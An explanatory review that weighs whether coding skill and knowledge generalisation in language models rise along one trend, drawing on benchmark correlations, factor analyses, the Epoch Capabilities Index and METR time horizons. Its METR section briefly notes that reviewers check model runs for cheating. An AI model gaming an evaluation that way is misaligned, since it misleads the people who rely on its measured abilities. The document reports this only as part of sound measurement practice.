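# Do coding and knowledge generalisation in large language models improve along the same trend?

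## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. Their developers then adapt them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The models have quickly become better at programming, and programming skill is easy to measure, so people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence rely heavily on it. They disagree about how much they can infer from progress in programming about the models' other abilities.

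The disagreement starts from a gap between how well language models code and how well they answer simple questions. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that the best programming model OpenAI sells can work for an hour and restructure a whole code base, while the free voice mode of the company's chatbot gets trivial questions wrong. Karpathy was comparing two products, one of them out of date, so part of the gap exists because one system is stronger than the other. But single models show a similar gap. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found the same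 kind of weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model already trained in step-by-step reasoning.

These gaps may be left over from a broad advance and may close as models improve, or programming may be on a separate trend, improving faster than the ability to use learned facts in new ways.

### How models learn and how researchers score them

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever a prediction is off. This stage gives the model its broad base of information about the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

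Post-training is the training developers do after pretraining. They may train the model further on example answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks which answers are good. "Verifiable" means that a deterministic procedure can label an answer right or wrong (Raschka, 2025, *The State Of LLMs 2025*). Mathematics and code are the typical cases. Code, for example, can be labelled by whether it passes its tests.

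This kind of training encourages models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way spontaneously begin to split problems into smaller calculations and to go back and forth between approaches. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube", while a model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

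A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. If the tasks have leaked into the training text, a high score may reflect memorisation. A trend line is a curve that analysts fit to the best scores over time. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models with long chains of thought appeared. Among models without long chains of thought, the figure is 6 points a year. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

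Such trend lines need benchmarks that span many generations of models, and few exist outside programming and mathematics. In a separate analysis of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What counts as knowledge generalisation

Knowledge generalisation means using a fact from training in a form, direction or combination that the training text did not contain. Suppose the text contains "A's mother is B" and nothing else about the pair. A model that can answer "Who is B's child?" has generalised the fact, because the question names the mother and asks for the child, which reverses the order in the training sentence.

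*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* writes a learned fact as A R B, where R is a relation such as "has as mother". The valid reversal is B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, "is the mother of". A model succeeds if, after learning the forward fact, it predicts A when given B and the inverse relation. A model that swapped the names but kept the relation would be overgeneralising, because it would produce "B's mother is A", which is false.

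Factual recall is the easier task of stating a fact in the direction in which the model learned it. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 in both directions. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, which it could do 79% of the time. For each of the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, they then gave it the parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded in 33% of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough to count. Since every pair came from GPT-4's own answers, it had the facts in some sense, but it usually could not name the child when given the parent. Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they could not inspect the training text to see in which order the names appeared.

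A model easily draws the reverse conclusion when the sentence about the mother is in the prompt, the text the user supplies, so ignorance of logic does not explain the failure. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore distinguish between inference from knowledge in the prompt, which is robust, and inference from knowledge in the weights, which is often brittle. This distinction helps explain the puzzle about programming. A model that restructures a code base can open the files and read the error messages, so much of what it has to reason about is in text it can read.

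Solving novel puzzles is another separate ability. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that carries over to new situations. Its examples, such as rearranging coloured blocks or completing unfamiliar visual patterns, require hardly any stored facts. Models of the time did badly on them, and worst on block problems whose wording researchers had disguised. The essay's author later added that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did much better on both the plain and disguised versions, and took this as significant evidence that language models can reason generally. This is real progress, but a model could make it and still be unable to name the son when given the mother.

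A chain of thought blurs these boundaries. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that must answer immediately has to combine two stored facts internally, which is latent reasoning. If it can write first, it can put down "1989" and then reason over that text. Chaudhry and colleagues found that training a model to think in this way helped greatly where a chain of forward facts led to the answer. On some of those questions, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt.

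Pure reversals have no such chain. The model has to guess candidates and check each one, as a person might run through famous actors and try to remember who their mothers are, and models often check them wrongly. Their accuracy was well above chance but well below what it is when the facts are in the prompt. So a claim about how fast knowledge generalisation improves has to specify both the kind of question and whether the model may think before answering.

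### The case for one trend and the case for several

People who read coding gains as a sign of general progress can point to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In it, a single score per model reproduces results on thirty-nine nominally different benchmarks with small errors. They can also cite the history of language models, which overtook specialised programs across language processing without training for particular tasks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that nobody its author knew had predicted that models trained mostly on English would be able to translate. Confident claims that language models could never do some particular thing have often proved wrong.

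It is also plausible that a model that learns from code to split up problems, check steps and back out of dead ends should be able to apply these habits elsewhere, because they are useful far beyond software. Some forecasting methods rely on abilities improving together. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting how well models carry out tasks autonomously. Some of them first predict a single summary of performance across benchmarks, then use it to predict a particular skill. On the view that abilities improve together, the failure with Tom Cruise's mother is a lag that should shrink as models' general ability rises.

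The argument for separate trends is that coding got so good because automatic tests give developers unlimited exact feedback, whereas writing and consulting, as The Decoder notes, have no clean metric to train against. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else (2025)* attributes coding's visible lead to the industry's long focus on automating engineering. Progress may also differ within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts especially strong short-term performance on software tasks that are easy to check.

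Stored knowledge may also require a different balance of model size and training text than coding does. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models at nine levels of computing power and tested whether a larger model or more text worked better at each level. Larger models helped more with knowledge questions, while more text helped more with code. The difference narrowed when they changed the mix of training text but persisted when they compared equal shares of relevant material. This is good evidence that the two skills respond differently to the same amount of computing power. However, the study used small models and tested mostly factual recall, so it doesn't establish how fast knowledge generalisation improves.

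*A Bear Case* goes much further, arguing that language models are competent only at problems whose solutions were in the training text and at problems very similar to those. It says people see more generality than there is because they have a poor idea of what the training text contained. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* makes the milder claim that adding knowledge to a model is more piecemeal work than most people realise. Coding and knowledge generalisation could follow separate curves even if *A Bear Case* is wrong, as long as training aimed at code improves coding more than it improves knowledge generalisation.

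Bengio and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether gains in reasoning will carry over beyond mathematics and programming, and that most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from those two fields. People in this debate often draw a comparison with computer hardware, in which processors improved much faster than memory for decades.

### Three meanings of a shared trend

People on both sides say that abilities improve "together", but they do not always mean the same thing. They may mean that models that score high on one test also score high on another, that both abilities improve at the same rate, or that a common cause, such as more training compute, improves both. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it settled the others.

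Scores on two tests can be strongly correlated but improve at very different rates. In a made-up example, one new model appears each year and both tests use the same scale.

| Year | Coding score | Knowledge generalisation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 24 |

Coding gains ten points a year and knowledge generalisation gains one, but the correlation between them is exactly 1, the highest possible value. The yearly scores differ from their own averages by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for coding, and by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for knowledge generalisation. Multiplying these distances year by year and adding the results gives 100. The correlation is that sum divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(1000 × 10), which is also 100. This division removes the effect of how widely each series spreads, so the correlation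 is 1 even though coding reaches 50 points in year 4 and knowledge generalisation, at its present pace, reaches 50 in year 30.

Real scores show a milder version of this. Amin (2026) compared 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, but the slope linking the two scores differed fivefold between developers, from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google. Two scores can therefore correlate strongly overall even when the relationship between them varies widely by developer. GPQA Diamond does not test knowledge generalisation, however, so these figures provide little evidence of how fast it improves.

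Rates of improvement are also hard to compare because they depend on each test's units. Ten points on a coding test and ten points on a test of reversed facts do not necessarily represent equal progress, and rescaling either test would change the ratio between the rates. A claim that one ability improves ten times as fast as another needs a common measure, or at least an explicit choice of scale.

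A common cause does not guarantee equal rates either. In the table, steadily growing compute could drive the growth in both columns but have ten times the effect on coding. Equal rates also don't require one ability to help the other, since a developer could improve each with separate data and teams. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Growing investment is then the common cause, and the abilities rise together as long as the money reaches each of them.

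Benchmark scores look roughly the same whether or not gains in coding carry over to knowledge generalisation, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Training experiments can do more to distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers can train a model on code, leave the rest of its training unchanged, and measure whether it gets better at using the facts it has learned.

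## Do models that code well also score well elsewhere?

On the benchmarks that researchers have compared, models that score high in coding tend to score high in mathematics, science and reasoning too. But part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, and the benchmarks barely test knowledge generalisation.

### One number for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and grew out of a paper called *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI uses the models that took several to work out which tests are harder. The method comes from education, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

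predicted score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the ability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. The slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is one half, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

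Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark scores and not release dates, developers or training compute. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to these two.

The slope matters a lot when comparing progress on two tests. For example, two tests could both have a difficulty of 150, but one could have a slope of 0.2 and the other 0.05.

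| Model's ability | Score on the test with slope 0.2 | Score on the test with slope 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 88% | 62% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

At an ability of 160, the term inside σ is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the steep test and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the shallow one, which gives scores of 88% and 62%. The ten-point gain in ability from 150 therefore adds 38 points to the steep test's score and 12 to the shallow one's. The next ten points of ability add about 10 and 11, because the model already gets most of the steep test's questions right.

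Real benchmarks differ in this way too. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write programs that learn from unusual data, have the same estimated difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. So even if coding scores rise much faster than scores on a knowledge test, the underlying abilities may have grown equally.

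The formula cannot establish that they did, because it represents each model's ability with a single number. If a model were very good at code and very bad at reversing facts, its ECI would fall somewhere between the two, and the mismatch would appear only as errors in the predicted scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index takes the highest score a model reached on each benchmark under any setting, such as more or less thinking effort. That could hide weaknesses that appear when a model has to answer at once.

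### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks pair by pair to see how far one number is justified. It used rank correlations, which measure how closely two tests agree on the order of models, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. It sorted the benchmarks into coding, mathematics, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics or reasoning as to its rank on another coding test.

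Some of these pairs share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated tests would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time, so the correlations for individual pairs are not very reliable. The medians are less affected by chance because they draw on 105 pairs. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the benchmarks and the ECI, but this is weaker evidence because the ECI is calculated from those same benchmarks.

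Principal component analysis is another way to examine the same agreement. Its first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no component would stand out.

When Epoch AI applied the method to the data behind the ECI, the first component captured about half of the total variance in scores. All its weights were positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science questions), 0.29 for Aider polyglot (code editing in several programming languages) and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). A model that scores high on this component is usually good at both science and code.

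The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps, such as doing office jobs in a simulated company or operating a desktop computer. It had negative weights for questions about videos and images and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise.

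Many models had no score on some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This assumes that models that score similarly on the tests they have taken would also score similarly on the others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test, so the estimates could make the agreement between benchmarks look stronger than it is.

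The pattern also appears without filled-in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests in the same way on every model, and included only the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.79, and the first component captured 79% of the variance. That is a larger share than in Epoch AI's data, which cover a wider range of tests and combine results from several sources.

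### Models with the same coding score

A strong overall correlation still leaves room for large differences between particular models. In Amin's *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond means that coding scores account for about half the variance in science scores, since 0.72 squared is 0.52. The line that fits the data best is

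GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

For a model that fixes 75% of the software problems, the line predicts a science score of about 85%, with a margin of 16 points either way, so anything from 69% to 100% would be unsurprising. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 74.9% and 73.3% on SWE-bench, but 85.7% and 71.0% on GPQA Diamond.

Coding scores are even less useful for predicting science scores among the models that code best. The top five models on SWE-bench scored within 1.3 points of one another, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points. The balance between a model's coding and science scores can also change without further training. When GPT-5.4 used more computation to answer questions, its science score rose 7.8 points relative to what the line would predict from its coding score.

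Developers also differ systematically. On average, Anthropic's models scored 6.9 points lower on GPQA Diamond than their coding scores would suggest, and Google's scored 5.5 points higher. Amin's slopes for individual developers come from only four to ten models each and could change with a few more releases. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, and a single researcher compiled them, so small differences between companies are weak evidence of a real difference.

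Anthropic's lean towards coding also appears in separate data. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with versions that use only software or only mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates these versions by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating the model's ability from the chosen benchmarks alone, as described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 would do as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

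Claude's software ECI has been above its general ECI in most generations, and its mathematics ECI has been below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general ECI. These figures can be based on as few as two benchmarks per subject. They also can't show whether software ability grows faster than mathematical ability across all models, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same rate as the general index.

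A developer can evidently improve coding faster than mathematics, at least for a few generations of models. Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as weak evidence that companies invest in each ability separately. The profile departs only modestly from the general pattern, since Claude models that are better at software than their predecessors have usually been better at mathematics too.

### Comparing models of the same age

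Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation between coding and knowledge scores. In the made-up table in the previous section, subtracting the steady yearly gain from each column removes every difference between the models. The perfect correlation came entirely from those yearly gains, so the table contains no evidence that a model that codes unusually well for its year also uses its knowledge unusually well.

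Epoch AI notes that this affects its own figures. Its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and models that close in age are more likely to rank differently on different tests. The same problem affects the correlations above 0.87 that Amin found within companies, because each company's models were released one after another.

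To remove the effect of time, we can fit a line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keep only the difference between each model's score and the line. A positive difference means the model scored higher than expected for its release date. If coding and science scores are related only because both rise over time, these differences should be uncorrelated.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. These were HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; MMLU, an exam covering dozens of school and university subjects; GPQA Diamond; and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this correction, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. The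 first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

MMLU is the closest of these five to a test of stored facts. After the correction, its correlation with each of the others was between 0.76 and 0.79, so models that programmed better than expected for their release date also tended to score higher than expected on MMLU. This is the most relevant result so far on whether coding and knowledge are correlated, although 19 models is a small sample and MMLU also tests some reasoning.

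Krakauer also found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and suggests that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. One pair of benchmarks is too little evidence for that conclusion. The correlation may rest on as few as five models, Krakauer's minimum for calculating one, and HumanEval had become so easy that the best models all scored near the maximum. The much higher correlation between HumanEval and MMLU deserves more weight because it comes from 19 models with complete data.

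Zhu found a similar pattern in a larger and newer sample, using factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but counts only the variance that tests share. The largest of the three factors Zhu extracted accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and a model's release date predicted about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the largest factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to just under 60%, but the three factors remained strongly correlated.

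Both corrections are imperfect. A straight line removes only steady progress, but the rise of the ECI sped up when models with long chains of thought appeared in late 2024, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from time. Zhu's 96 configurations also include the same model at different levels of thinking effort, and extra effort may raise many scores at once. Release date also stands in for better data, better algorithms and more compute, so removing its effect removes real progress too. The corrected figures, which are lower but still substantial, are the right ones for a forecaster who wants to know whether this year's best model at coding is also the best at science.

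Model size may play a similar role to age. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in a set of openly available models is largely a proxy for their size. Zhu reports that controlling for size in that study lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

### One factor or several

Researchers disagree about how many factors explain the differences in models' scores, partly because they use different rules for deciding when a factor is real. If a single factor explained them all, a model's overall level would be enough to predict its score on a new test.

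Parallel analysis, a common rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors found in random data of the same shape. Zhu's benchmarks yield one factor under this rule. So do the ten benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where the factor accounts for 75% of the variance. That paper concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic cognitive skills to cover what they miss.

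In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors in the scores instead of one. They labelled each factor according to the tasks most strongly tied to it. None of the eight is a coding factor, and the labels include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, exact adherence to facts and figures, and graduate-level reasoning.

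Part of the difference comes from the method. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than the average test, and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient when there are many tests and few models. Even random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would produce several factors that pass it. The researchers also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which tends to split a general factor into several specific ones.

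The choice of tests also matters, because finding a single factor among similar tests does not guarantee finding one across a more varied set. On Zhu's twelve benchmarks, both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis give one factor. Maimon and colleagues used a far more varied set than the usual coding, mathematics and science tests, including summaries, conversation, legal and medical questions, and ethical judgements.

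*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a dominant general factor in public leaderboard data, but also links between particular tests that this factor did not explain. Among models with similar general factor scores, those that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

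After Krakauer subtracted the first component, the remainder for HumanEval grouped with that for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and the remainder for GPQA Diamond grouped with that for MATH, a test of harder mathematics. HumanEval's remainder had a correlation of −0.68 with GPQA Diamond's and −0.40 with MMLU's. When five tests have almost equal weights in a component, subtracting it forces the correlations among the remainders to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping may be real, but the correlations are negative mostly because of the subtraction, so they are not good evidence that better coding comes at the expense of science and knowledge.

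The grouping may also have become more pronounced. The first component captured 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If that drop is real, coding scores now predict other abilities less well. However, only four models from the later period had all the scores, and Krakauer says there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

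Zhu tested how many factors are useful for prediction. He hid the scores on one benchmark, summarised the other eleven as either one factor or three, and used each summary to predict the hidden scores. He did this in turn for four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as handling customers' banking requests or working in a computer terminal. With linear methods, which were the most accurate, three factors gave better predictions than one, lowering the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also worked better for the other eight benchmarks. With methods based on decision trees, one factor worked better.

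The improvement is therefore real under the best methods, but small. A model's general level accounts for most of what can be predicted about its score on one of these tests, and its particular strengths add a little. This supports using coding scores as a rough guide to performance on broadly similar tests.

### The missing tests

Few, if any, of these tests isolate knowledge generalisation. GPQA Diamond and MMLU require stored knowledge, and some of their questions may require combining facts in new ways. But a model could also score well by recalling facts roughly as they appeared in its training text, or by reasoning well about the answer options. Neither test measures whether a model that has learned "A is B" can infer "B is A".

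Maimon and colleagues found that GPQA belonged to the same factor as graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, belonged with long-document comprehension. They attribute this to TriviaQA mainly testing whether models can find evidence in a text. A model that reads the answer in a document is not drawing on facts in its weights, so the split between these two question-answering tests has little to do with recall or knowledge generalisation.

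Nearly every pair of tests so far has had a positive correlation, which is some evidence that knowledge generalisation will follow the same pattern. But the tests are mostly ones that developers know about, report and try to improve on, as Krakauer points out, so they are not a random sample of abilities. An ability that nobody measures or trains for could lag behind without lowering any of the correlations above.

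Epoch AI suggests testing this by taking a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure its questions have not leaked into training, and checking whether it correlates with the general component. One obstacle it mentions is that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training text. Another is that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, which could make abilities look more separate than they are. A test of reversed facts would be a good candidate if researchers ran it on a few dozen models of about the same age. If the models came from many different years, even an ability unrelated to coding would appear to rise along with coding ability.

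## How fast different abilities have improved

Scores on two benchmarks can be closely correlated and still rise at very different speeds. To compare the speeds, analysts need a unit that means the same thing for both abilities. They have tried the percentage of questions a model gets right, its ability relative to other models, and the time a person takes to do the same work. Which ability appears to be improving faster can depend on the unit.

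### Percentages and relative scores

In percentage points, coding seems to have improved much faster than knowledge. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the problems in October 2024, and Claude Opus 5 solved 97% by July 2026, a gain of 48 points in 21 months. Scores on the MMLU knowledge exam rose only 5.4 points over an earlier 21 months, from 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. The coding gain is about nine times as large, but GPT-4 was already within 13.6 points of a perfect MMLU score, so no later model could have gained 48.

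Odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, partly adjust for the 100% ceiling on scores. Kaliaperumal fitted a line to 14 SWE-bench scores and found that the odds of solving a problem multiply by about 5.8 each year. On MMLU, GPT-4's odds were 86.4 to 13.6, or 6.4, and o1's were 11.2. Between those two models, the odds multiplied by about 1.4 each year.

Even this comparison depends on details of the tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors in their official answers. If models are marked wrong on all of these questions, the highest possible score is 93.5%. The odds of a correct answer on the remaining questions then rose from about 12 to 54, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year instead of the 1.4 calculated without this correction.

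Flaws in SWE-bench make models look better than they are. Given only a bug's description, models can name the file that contains it far more often in the benchmark's code repositories than in others, which suggests that they have memorised parts of the benchmark's repositories. Margondai and colleagues also cite estimates that leaked solutions and weak tests inflate SWE-bench scores severalfold. Kaliaperumal's series mixes companies' own reported results with independent ones. Coding probably improved faster than exam performance over these periods, but the scores are too unreliable to establish how much faster.

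The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling problem, but its software and mathematics versions can't show which subject is improving faster, because Epoch AI rescales both to match the pace of the general index. Suppose the gap between the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, was originally 30 units in mathematics and 10 in software. Epoch AI would rescale both gaps to 20 points. The two versions can still show a sudden jump, or one company's models going from weak to strong in a subject.

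### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities in human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on how other models perform. It finds the task length at which a model fails half the time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks, it relies on expert estimates. A model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

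METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In the notation of its later work, the curve has the form

probability of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same one that the ECI uses. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. With β at 0.6, roughly the average on METR's original tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a 35% chance on a four-hour task. It would have at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

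A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR timed people who were new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably be faster.

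METR's first results showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

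The newest time horizons are much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where it would fail. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Since May it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The apparent acceleration in the newest horizons could therefore be partly a statistical artefact.

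Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without its underlying ability improving any faster.

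### Lower levels and slower growth

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same unit to nine existing benchmarks to test whether software was unusual.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
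| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 0.6 doublings a year |

Computer use was behind software but appears to have improved at about the same rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling, computer use would take just under two years to reach software's current level. METR estimated the delay at about two years. If both abilities keep doubling every four months, computer use will stay about two years behind, with a horizon 50 times shorter. The size of the gap in 2025 therefore doesn't show how fast computer use was improving.

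Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, an ability grows 2.3-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, so the ratio between them would grow 28-fold. But Tesla's software is not a language model, so its slow progress is weak evidence that a language model's abilities will improve at different rates.

The comparison has other weaknesses. METR used published scores and did not run the tests itself. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as it does on METR's software tasks. Many human times were also estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on the questions.

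The choice of benchmarks may also have left out abilities that improve slowly. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may prefer to build tests in fields where they expect progress soon. METR had few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether weak abilities generally catch up or stagnate. It found exponential growth in every domain it examined, which gives some support to the view that abilities improve together, but the sample leans towards abilities that were already improving.

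Since then, models have become too good for several of these tests to measure their progress well. Margondai and colleagues write that in late 2023 the best model scored 39% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 65% for experts with doctorates. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. The strongest models now do about as well on GPQA Diamond questions that take people a long time as on ones people answer quickly, so METR's method no longer produces a meaningful time horizon for those models on that test.

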